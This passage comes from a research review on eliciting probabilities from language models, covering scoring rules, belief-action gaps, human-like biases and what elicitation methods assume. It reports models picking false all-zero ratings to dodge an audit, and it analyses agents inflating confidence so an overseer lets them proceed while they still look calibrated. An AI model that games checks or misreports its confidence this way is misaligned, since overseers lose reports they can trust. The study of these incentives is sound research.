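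Under the linear score, 100% is the best report only for a risk-neutral agent. An agent with square-root utility should report about 84%. With logarithmic utility, the linear score turns into the logarithmic scoring rule, and the best report is 70% again. The researcher should therefore tell the model that only its average score matters, or use the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize.

No published study appears to have scored a model's answers to real questions with the linear rule. Several studies have compared what models can work out with what they do, mostly by letting them decline to answer.

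### Bare gambles and real questions

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on graduate-level science questions with four options. Under the most extreme scoring, a wrong answer lost a point, and a correct answer or a refusal earned nothing. A model that isn't certain should then refuse, so it doesn't need to estimate its confidence precisely. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

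The same models were then given the same payoffs without a science question. They could pick one of four boxes or decline, and they declined 93% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently identify a gamble with nothing to win as a bad one. Overconfidence could explain part of the difference between the two tasks, since a model that is certain of its answer expects to lose nothing by giving it. GPT-4o, however, answered only about half of the science questions correctly.

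GPT-4o scored much better when Wu and colleagues split the task into separate prompts. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost eight, and a refusal scored zero. The model averaged −3.21 points per question, and listing the steps in a single prompt left the average at −3.29. When the model answered, estimated its confidence and weighed the payoffs in three successive prompts, the average rose to −0.05, which is still slightly worse than refusing every question.

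In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) also supplied the probability. Moon showed small open models a question, their own answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". Abstaining earned a fixed number of points, so answering was worthwhile only when the probability was above a certain threshold. Moon measured how much the models' choices changed when this threshold moved from 50% to 90%, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

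Across 12 versions of four models, the average was 0.04 with a real question and 0.18 without one. For the Tulu 3 versions, it was 0.03 to 0.05 with a question and 0.30 to 0.51 without. The test without a question used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold, so its figures are less certain. Some models also gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so they were partly disagreeing with the premise.

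Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide whether to answer questions themselves, with an explicit option to abstain, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

### Payoffs printed and payoffs inferred

These experiments concern decisions to answer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reports directly, and in one of its conditions a false report scored best.

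The models answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. A verifier can check a rating by replacing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. Checking every part takes a lot of computation, so the verifier checks only some of them and subtracts the squared error of each rating it checks.

The best report depends on how the verifier picks the parts to check. Suppose two parts each change the answer half the time, and the verifier checks one of them with three replacements. Even a truthful rating of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083, because three trials give a noisy estimate.

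- If the verifier picks a part at random, truthful ratings have an expected penalty of 0.083, and ratings of zero have one of 0.333.
- If the verifier picks parts in proportion to their ratings, a model that rates everything zero avoids any check and any penalty.

The squared error is proper, but checking in proportion to the ratings makes the overall scheme improper. Zhang and colleagues described one of the two checking policies to Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models then chose from a menu that included truthful ratings, all zeros and inflated ratings, and was the same under both policies.

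When the prompt showed the expected reward beside each option, the models followed the incentive "almost deterministically". They overwhelmingly chose all zeros under proportional checking and truthful ratings under random checking. When they had to infer the rewards from the policy description, they adapted much less and chose the truthful option far less often.

The printed-reward result shows less than it may seem to, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, and they needed only to find the largest number. The result does show that the models would select a false report when both the instructions and the payoffs favored it.

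The weaker result without printed rewards has several possible causes. Picking the truthful option may require a model to know what influenced its answer, and models are often wrong about this. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a single important paragraph when removing any of the ten would have changed its answer. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on managing inventory, warns against combining "did not know" and "knew but did not act" in one measure. The response format also put the choice before a one-sentence reason, so the model had little room to calculate unless it had reasoned beforehand.

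Zhang and colleagues also ran repeated rounds in which the models saw their scores. Proportional checking led to more ratings of zero, and the pattern was clearer in the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some models can therefore respond to an incentive after experiencing it, even if they don't work it out from a description.

### Handing the model its probability

A model may also fail to act on a probability because it gets the payoff arithmetic wrong. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests this with GPT-5.5, using the nine decisions about whether to label a case positive. In one version, the model saw only the probability it had stated earlier and the penalties for the two kinds of error. The table shows how often it made the decision that its stated probability implied.

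| What the model saw when deciding | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The data, in a separate window | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The data and its stated probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Its stated probability only | 87.7% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning can weigh the costs, so its few mismatches in separate windows probably came from using a different probability.

When the model answered without reasoning, giving it the probability barely helped. It only had to compare two products, such as 0.2 × 7 and 0.8 × 3, and still got about one in eight decisions wrong. This looks like a failure to apply the costs, although Sun and colleagues note that the model may not have fully adopted the probability it was given.

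In an older experiment, a model calculated which option to choose and then chose another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024. The model repeatedly pressed one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. It had to write out a standard algorithm that values each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus, which is larger for buttons the model has seldom pressed. It then had to calculate the values and press the button with the highest one.

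The model's written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried.

The most natural explanation is that the familiar rewards in the model's context influenced its choice more than its own calculation did. Indifference to reward doesn't explain the choice well, because the greedy option also pursues reward. A habit of honesty doesn't either, since the model wasn't reporting anything. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a related loss in strategic games, where models earned less than they could have if they had acted on beliefs they had already written down.

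Evidence from smaller models is less reliable. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the right option in 41.6% of the cases where its reasoning was correct, compared with 33% expected from random choice. But its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, so its main problem was working out the right option.

### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

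GPT-5.5's results suggest that reasoning solves the problem. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller improvement. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap was the value it lost by not making the best move given those beliefs.

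Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. But the values Okcu and colleagues inferred for the model before reasoning predicted only 29% of its moves in new positions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a better estimate of what the model valued. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

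Reasoning models did much worse in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the earlier experiment in which models kept answering despite high penalties. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 made the choice implied by its stated confidence 18% of the time without reasoning and 12% with it. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

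When the researchers instead used the reasoning version's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.61 to −0.03.

The results probably conflict because the models were reasoning about different things. GPT-5.5 only had to weigh the payoffs. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had to solve a very hard question, and could spend thousands of tokens on it without considering whether to answer. Wu and colleagues got better results when they used a separate prompt for weighing the payoffs, which supports this explanation. Longer reasoning should help only if some of it is about the score.

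### Three explanations and what they predict

A model that reports 70% under the linear score may be able to derive the best report but fail to apply it. It may instead have a habit of answering honestly that overrides the score, or it may not want a high score (setting aside whether a model can want anything). The table shows the report each explanation predicts when the model's belief is 70%. "Long reasoning" means reasoning with room to consider the score.

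| Explanation | Quadratic rule | Linear score, little reasoning | Linear score, long reasoning | Linear payoffs for a neutral number, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to apply knowledge | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100 |
| Habit of honest reporting | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100 |
| No wish for the score | 70% | 70% | 70% | No particular number |

Lengthening the reasoning distinguishes the first explanation from the other two, and the version in the last column separates those two. In that version, the model sets a dial from 0 to 100 instead of reporting a probability. It earns that many points if the candidate wins and 100 minus that many if the candidate loses. The payoffs are the same as before, but setting the dial to 100 isn't a false statement, so a habit of honesty gives no reason to avoid it. Danz and colleagues similarly removed the belief question and had people choose among bare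 lotteries.

The existing evidence suggests that in several cases, particularly GPT-5.5 without reasoning and Gemma 2, the models failed to apply what they knew. There is less evidence about whether models have a habit of honest reporting. Some models chose all zeros under proportional checking, which shows that an explicit instruction can override any such habit, but choosing an option from a menu is different from answering a question falsely. The unresponsive models in the penalty experiment may have had a habit of always answering.

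A report of 70% under the linear score also isn't necessarily a mistake. The model is asked for its probability, but a different number would earn a higher expected score, so it can't both answer honestly and maximize that score. A researcher who wants to know the model's belief needs the honest answer.

A researcher should also try several wordings before concluding that a model ignores a rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. The wording used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases with the threshold at 100%, where a model should always abstain. Thirteen produced abstention rates above 80%.

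## Human reporting biases in the answers of models

A model that ignores a scoring rule may still misreport its belief. It learned to state probabilities from human text, so it may write the kind of number that people usually write. Some well-known biases in people's reports also appear in models' answers.

### Biases in people's reports

People often answer 50% when they have no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many of these answers stand for the phrase "fifty-fifty", which expresses ignorance rather than a probability. People also favor multiples of 5 and 10. The usual explanation is that they round to signal that an estimate is rough, but *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain* (2020) argues that the brain itself represents probabilities in steps.

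Two more biases appear when people revise a probability. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The economist David Grether described departures from this rule with two weights:

odds after the test = 9ᵃ × (odds before the test)ᵇ.

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. For people who update too cautiously, a is below 1, and for people who neglect the *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease, b is below 1. The table shows the probability of disease after a positive test, in percent, when one weight is 0.5 and the other is 1. The last column is for someone who gives 80% weight to the correct answer and 20% to an answer of 50%.

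| Base rate | Bayes' rule | Cautious updating | Base-rate neglect | Mixed with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 47.5 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 85.5 | 73.5 |

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people revised their estimates of an AI system's accuracy only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The paper suggests that they noticed only part of the evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic explanation of base-rate neglect is that people judge how well a case fits a stereotype and forget how rare such cases are. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives both underreaction and base-rate neglect from limited trust in the stated accuracy of the evidence. People who suspect that tests are worthless react too little to a result, and people who assume that tests are perfect react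 too much and neglect the base rate.

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber offer another common explanation, *cognitive uncertainty*. People who aren't sure how to work out the answer compromise between their calculation and a default such as 50%. As the last column shows, this compromise can look like base-rate neglect when the disease is rare and like cautious updating when it is more common. In Enke and Graeber's experiments, people who were less sure of their answers stayed closer to the default. Unlike the pull to the center under the binarized rule, this effect doesn't depend on how the experimenter pays participants.

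People's probabilities also break the rules of addition. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, 85% of participants judged that Linda, whose description fits a feminist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is the *conjunction fallacy*. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), attribute such errors to noise. They assume that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and sometimes misread a memory. If this happens 10% of the time, someone who should answer p will on average answer

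0.8p + 10%.

The *Bayesian sampler*, a rival model, assumes that people imagine a few cases and combine the result with a prior belief. With eight imagined cases and a weak prior centered on 50%, it gives the same formula, which was also used to calculate the last column of the table.

### Round numbers and fifty-fifty in models

Models round even more than people do. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), another version of *Rescaling confidence*, asked six models for their confidence in about 3,100 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The three numbers each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

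A 2024 study cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) had already found that models' confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of 5. Models can also favor a few numbers when they estimate probabilities other than confidence in their own answers. When *Beyond Calibration* asked Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities that a label did or didn't apply to a text, the model used only eight different numbers, and 5% and 95% made up 70% of its answers.

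A model's answer of 50% may mean "no idea" or be a real estimate, depending on the question. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, asked four models from 2024 to forecast 100 events. The most common forecast and the median forecast were close to 50%. But some of the events were about as likely as not, such as a French weather station recording a higher temperature one week later, so 50% was often a sensible answer.

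Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found the opposite with everyday situations, such as how likely traffic was to be worse than usual after an accident. They collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each of 210 statements and compared them with 30 answers from each of eight reasoning models. People's ratings clustered near 0, 50 and 100, with many in between, but the models rarely answered near 50, even for statements that people typically rated there.

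In Arnold and colleagues' urn experiment, however, several newer models often answered exactly 50%, perhaps because the prompt described that number as "no information".

### Updating and base rates in models

Bini and colleagues asked models ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on base rates, and collected 100 answers to each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so for eight questions, and Llama 3 70B for five. Larger and newer models were therefore less human-like on these questions, but more human-like on questions about preferences.

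The questions are famous, so the better models may have learned the correct answers from textbooks. Jhang avoided this by writing new base-rate problems, some with the same test accuracy as in the table above. Prompting models without reasoning mode to show the steps of the calculation removed most of their error on these problems.

There is less evidence about cautious updating. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the results of Bayes' rule, and smaller models' beliefs correlated less. All the models departed from the rule, even when prompted to follow it.

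### Addition errors, old and new

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, separately and in combination. Half the pairs were about the weather in England, such as rain and cold.

Suppose a model believes there is a 40% chance of rain, a 20% chance of cold without rain, and a 60% chance of rain or cold. The first two add up to the third. A model that follows the noise formula would report 42%, 26% and 58%, so the first two reports would add up to 10 points more than the third. The formula multiplies each belief by 0.8 and then adds 10 points, and adding two reports and subtracting one leaves 10 of those points over. The extra points cancel in a rule that adds and subtracts equal numbers of terms.

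As with people, all four models made errors that were close to zero for balanced rules and grew as the rules became less balanced. Their repeated answers also varied most when the average answer was near 50%, as people's do. Larger models made smaller errors and gave less variable answers, but none was fully coherent.

However, neither pattern is very distinctive. Zhu and Griffiths note that a model that always answered 50% would produce the same pattern of errors. On any scale with fixed ends, answers that average close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary.

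In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions that 553 people had answered before the 2020 US election. Each person had given 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states or combinations of states. GPT-5 answered the questions 553 times, each time in the role of a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant.

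| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors in which it was rated likelier than both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap from 100% for both candidates in one state, in points | 24.8 | 0.004 |
| Average gap from 100% for all four outcomes in two states, in points | 125 | 0.1 |

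The gap of 125 points is too large for noise or a default of 50% to explain alone. Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would miss by only 100 points.

GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, which made consistency easier. The six questions about single states came first, so it could subtract Biden's chance from 100 to get Trump's. But the prompt asked for first impressions from a particular kind of person, which may have encouraged human errors. Without a version that leaves out the role, it's unclear whether the remaining 18.8% were GPT-5's own mistakes or came from playing the role.

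GPT-5 also differed from people in how its errors were related. Its tendencies to make "and" errors and "or" errors had a correlation of 0.97 across runs, compared with 0.03 in people. The high correlation could arise if GPT-5 calculated "A or B" by adding its ratings of A and B and subtracting its rating of "A and B". If it rated "A and B" 3 points higher than B, its answer for "A or B" would then be 3 points lower than A.

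Newer models are less consistent when they cannot see their earlier answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes contradictions between separately requested forecasts as typical, and Andrews and Sarkar found enough of them to guarantee a bettor a profit. But models differ widely. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models gave overall probabilities that matched those implied by their parts. Two were accurate to within about 2 points on average, while three had persistent inconsistencies that varied from question to question.

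### Copying, noise or a shared cause

If a model rates "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", it may have copied a human error, may hold a coherent but noisy belief, or may estimate probabilities by a process that goes wrong in the same way as the human one. A researcher trying to recover the model's belief needs to know which explanation is right, because noise can be averaged out or corrected, but a copied number may not reflect any belief.

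Models may copy human reporting biases because, as *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (2025) points out, models trained on human text produce similar text, including its errors. This explains rounding well, since "95%" is much more common in writing than "93%". It explains addition errors less well, because larger models imitate text better but make fewer of these errors. However, later training may have removed errors that the models originally copied.

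Noise can produce a conjunction fallacy without copying. Suppose a model believes there is a 30% chance of one event and a 28% chance of that event and another both happening. If each report varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the model will report a higher probability for the conjunction 39% of the time. The best evidence for this explanation is that the larger models in Zhu and Griffiths's study gave less variable answers and were also more coherent. But random variation of this kind can't reverse the order more than half the time, so it can't explain a result like the 85% in the Linda study.

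Random variation does not explain most of the inconsistency in the answers of the decision model Jev. In *Beyond Calibration*, the sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by an average of 6.4 percentage points, about five times as much as random variation would produce. Averaging two answers to each question reduced the gap only to 6.3 points.

Averaging doesn't rule out the kind of noise Costello and Watts describe, because that noise also shifts the average. But under their formula, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, because 0.8p + 10% and 0.8(100% − p) + 10% do. Jev's answers added up to 105% on average. Qwen's written probabilities also added up to 105% on average, but its token probabilities added up to only 74%. Qwen therefore erred in opposite directions depending on how the researchers read its answer, so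 at least some of the bias must arise between the estimate and the report.

Zhu and Griffiths argue that when a model predicts the next word, it implicitly averages over possible explanations of the text so far. If it treats an event's probability as one of the unknowns, its answer will combine the evidence with a prior, as in the Bayesian sampler. This shared cause would explain why several models and people show the same pattern. However, the derivation assumes that the model truthfully reports its underlying estimate, and belief elicitation experiments are meant to test whether it does. GPT-5's errors are structured differently, which also counts against a shared cause, at least for that model.

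*ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a language model's conjunction fallacies suggest the same errors in people are weak evidence of an underlying probabilistic process. A reader objected that the essay measured biases in the training data, and that a better test would compare the model's answers with how often each one appeared in that data.

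### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers can rewrite famous problems so that a model can't recognize them. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) changed some of its 61 reasoning problems partly for this reason. Jhang cites a 2024 study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made fewer conjunction errors after the researchers replaced the key words in a Linda problem with meaningless codes. The result is consistent with copying, but the codes also removed the stereotype that would make "feminist" seem likely, so a model with real beliefs should also make fewer errors. A better version keeps the stereotype and changes the person, as in Jhang's story about a birdwatching truck driver.

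*Latent Coherence* based some of its questions on invented facts so that models couldn't answer from memory. Copying answers to known questions therefore can't explain inconsistencies in the answers to these invented questions, but general habits of writing numbers still could.

Unusual scales test those habits. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model with 95% confidence should report 98, and a report of 95 would mean only 87.5%. Dai and Wang found that models barely adapted when the scale started at 60, and that they still preferred round numbers on irregular scales such as 0 to 73. This is the strongest evidence of copying for any of the biases. The rounded numbers were still informative, since on the ordinary scale models gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 74% to 88% of the time, counting ties as half. The models therefore seem to have a real estimate that they express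 in a few familiar numbers.

Changing the scale can also create new errors, as it did when Jhang used smaller scales. Models repeated numbers from the question much less often on those scales, but Jhang does not establish whether they copied less or had fewer matching numbers to choose from.

Another test is to ask the model, in separate context windows, what a typical person would answer and what it thinks the probability is. If the two answers match and both contain the human error, the model is more likely to be copying human answers. If only the first contains the error, the model can imitate the bias without sharing it. Large models can also adopt a bias on request. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, their updates shifted in the expected direction and by about the right amount when the prompt gave them Grether's formula with biased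 weights.

But models are poor at predicting people without such instructions. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six models simulate 391 people who had read online comments and revised their opinions. The models chose neutral positions too often, and changed their opinions more often than the people did but by smaller amounts. In Kamath and colleagues' study, assigning personas didn't reproduce the variety of human answers either. A model could be copying an inaccurate idea of what people say, so researchers should compare its own answer with both its prediction of a person's answer and real human data.

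*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal activity rather than from the numbers they write. It found that at most 0.2% of the pairs of statements it tested met all four of its conditions for coherence. This suggests that the incoherence doesn't come only from how models write numbers. But the test allowed almost no margin for error, so slight measurement noise would have been enough to make a pair fail.

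Finally, a bias that affects only written numbers should disappear when the model makes choices. If a model writes 95% for two events but reliably prefers to bet on one of them, its estimates are finer-grained than the numbers it reports. Yamin and colleagues' clinical results fit this explanation, although the models may instead have made a new estimate in each context window.

A direct choice between betting on "truck driver" and "truck driver and birdwatcher" would be too easy a test of the conjunction fallacy, because the first bet obviously wins whenever the second does. The researcher should instead find the matching probability of each bet in separate context windows. If the second bet has the higher matching probability, even after many repetitions, the error affects the model's choices as well as the numbers it writes. Published studies of language models don't seem to include this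 test.

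## What each method assumes, and whether models meet it

Each elicitation method depends on assumptions about the agent answering. In the table, "yes" means the method can measure the agent's belief incorrectly if the assumption fails.

| Assumption | Plain question | Quadratic rule | Binarized rule | Lottery mechanism | Price list | Exchangeable events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief exists before the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
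| The agent wants the prize | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent believes it will be paid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent has no other stake in the event or the report | Report only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent always prefers a higher chance of the prize | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent is risk neutral | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The agent understands the rule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each choice | Each choice |
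| The agent treats tasks separately | No | If other tasks pay | If other tasks pay | If other tasks pay | Yes | Yes |
| One agent answers throughout | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The plain question avoids most of these assumptions but requires the agent to answer honestly without a reward. The lottery mechanism and the price list also assume the agent isn't ambiguity averse. Methods that use bins share the assumptions of their payment rule.

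### Two farmers who make the same choices

The assumption about other stakes is the hardest to check, even with people. The farmer from the discussion of the binarized rule thinks rain has an 80% chance and would value an $8 prize twice as much if it stayed dry. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, because the value of the prize depends on how the event turns out. A second farmer thinks rain has a two-thirds chance and values the prize equally in any weather. Under the binarized rule, both farmers would do best to report two-thirds, so a researcher couldn't tell their beliefs apart from their reports alone.

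| | Belief in rain | Value of prize if it rains | Value of prize if dry | Value of a bet on rain | Value of a bet on dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 80% | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Second farmer | 66.7% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.667 × 1.2 = 0.8 | 0.333 × 1.2 = 0.4 |

Both farmers assign a value of 1.2m to a lottery with a known chance m of the prize, so both consider the bet on rain as good as a lottery with a 67% chance of the prize. They would also make the same choice between any other bets on the weather, because the value of every such bet depends on the same two numbers, 0.8 and 0.4.

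A matching utility exists for any belief strictly between 0 and 100%. In each kind of weather, it equals the first farmer's value multiplied by the old belief in that weather and divided by the new belief. For a new belief of 50%, the values are 1.6 in rain and 0.8 in dry weather.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* explains that scoring rules, matching probabilities and clock auctions all have this problem, because each has the subject choose from a menu of bets. Both farmers' beliefs and values fit the choices perfectly, so the fit can't show which beliefs the subject holds. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra reached this conclusion in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996). Experimenters avoid the problem by assuming that the prize has the same value whatever happens.

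Money that depends on the event causes a similar problem. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) analyzes lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes (a note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the expert names a price for it). If the expert's utility is linear in money, all three reveal the true belief. If utility is nonlinear but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, while scoring rules and notes give a wrong answer, with an error that disappears as the payments approach zero. An expert with both nonlinear utility and an outside stake can give a wrong answer under any of the three.

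Small payments don't solve the problem of outside stakes. Suppose a person with square-root utility will have $20 if the urn is Red and $10 if it is Blue, before any payment for the report. Under the quadratic rule with tiny payments, this person reports their believed odds of Red multiplied by u′($20)/u′($10), which is 0.71. If they believe Red is 80% likely, or 4 to 1, they report 74%.

### Prizes that models never receive

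Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that bets and scoring rules are ineffective for measuring what language models believe. A model can't receive the money, and it might not care about money even if it could.

The first objection is that the model may not believe it will receive the promised reward. People stop trusting an experimenter who breaks promises, but a model in a new context window has no record of promises broken in earlier ones. It may still have learned from its training text that researchers promise models tips and never pay them. A researcher can make the promise more credible by offering extra searches as the reward and delivering them during the first few rounds in the same window.

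The second objection, that the model may not want the prize, is harder to answer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy, so the models had consistent preferences in this sense.

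The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompts came in 8,400 pairs. In one prompt of each pair, the model was told that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked highly. In the other, the promised outcome was one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged the work without seeing the promises. The table shows how often the panel preferred the first version in each comparison, excluding ties.

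| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it. The models also reacted to harmful promised outcomes, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't improve their work. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that offering models money raised the motivation they reported before a task, while their performance fell slightly.

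A reward can make a truthful report the agent's best choice, and it can make the agent think harder about the question. The first purpose only requires the agent to prefer one prize or lottery to another, and models can make such choices consistently. The second also requires the reward to motivate the agent, and the evidence that it motivates models is discouraging. A researcher who wants a carefully considered probability would do better to ask for careful reasoning than to promise a prize. However, Zhou and Ackerman tested promises about the outside world, not a resource that the model could use in its own task.

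### Training that also rewards approval

Training with a scoring rule doesn't require the model to want or expect anything, because the algorithm changes the model directly. But a reward for something else can still distort the reports. Suppose a coding agent reports how likely a change is to work, and an overseer lets it proceed only if the report is high enough. If training rewards completed work as well as accurate reports, it can push the agent's reports too high, because the agent can complete the work only if it is allowed to proceed.

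Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze this situation. Apart from a constant, the agent's expected reward is

−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R,

where p is the true chance of success, r is the report, q(r) is the chance of approval and R is the value of the task. The weights w_C and w_A show how much training rewards calibration and approved work.

If the overseer approves every report at or above a threshold t, an agent with a lower chance of success gains by reporting t whenever

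w_A × R > w_C × (t − p)².

If the true chance is 70%, the threshold is 90% and R is 1, the right side is 0.04 × w_C, so exaggeration is worthwhile once approved work has more than 4% of the weight of calibration. Because the quadratic rule barely penalizes small errors, even a small reward for approval can outweigh the penalty.

A gradual approval rule also distorts reports. If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence, the best report is p + w_A × R / (2w_C), up to a limit of 100%. When R is 1 and approval has a tenth of the weight of calibration, the best report is 5 percentage points too high unless it reaches that limit. The point that Damani and colleagues award for a correct answer doesn't have this effect, because the model gets it whatever confidence it reports.

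An ordinary calibration test can miss misreporting. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of success on half of its tasks and an 84% chance on the rest. If it reports 91% every time, it passes a 90% threshold on every task and looks perfectly calibrated, because 91% of its attempts succeed. But the overseer can no longer use its reports to identify the risky tasks. A calibration test can detect an agent that instead exaggerates every report by 5 points. A bound derived by Lovén and colleagues implies that about 2,400 outcomes at the same reported level are enough, with a 5% risk of either kind of error.

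Lovén and colleagues tested their theory by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, in 540 experimental configurations. The results supported all five of their hypotheses, and they replicated the findings on two more families of open models. This shows that the highest-scoring reports tend to be exaggerated, but training could move a model by a different amount than selecting among finished answers does.

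In this analysis, "approval" means permission to act. Human raters can create a similar incentive if they prefer confident-sounding answers, and Lovén and colleagues cite evidence that reward systems trained on human preferences favor such answers.

Paying more for accuracy reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, studied experts who care about a decision based on their reports, such as a climate scientist with ties to a company that builds flood barriers. They proved that no payment scheme with a finite budget can always produce the decision that the experts' true beliefs would justify. When a city's spending rises in proportion to the experts' average belief, the unavoidable error is at least on the order of

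(γ / β) × (ℓ² / n),

where γ is the experts' total stake in the decision, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how steeply spending rises with belief, and n is the number of experts.

Consulting more experts reduces the error if their total stake stays the same. But if training has given a model a stake in approval, a developer who consults ten copies of it also multiplies the total stake by ten and loses the advantage.

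### One model in many windows

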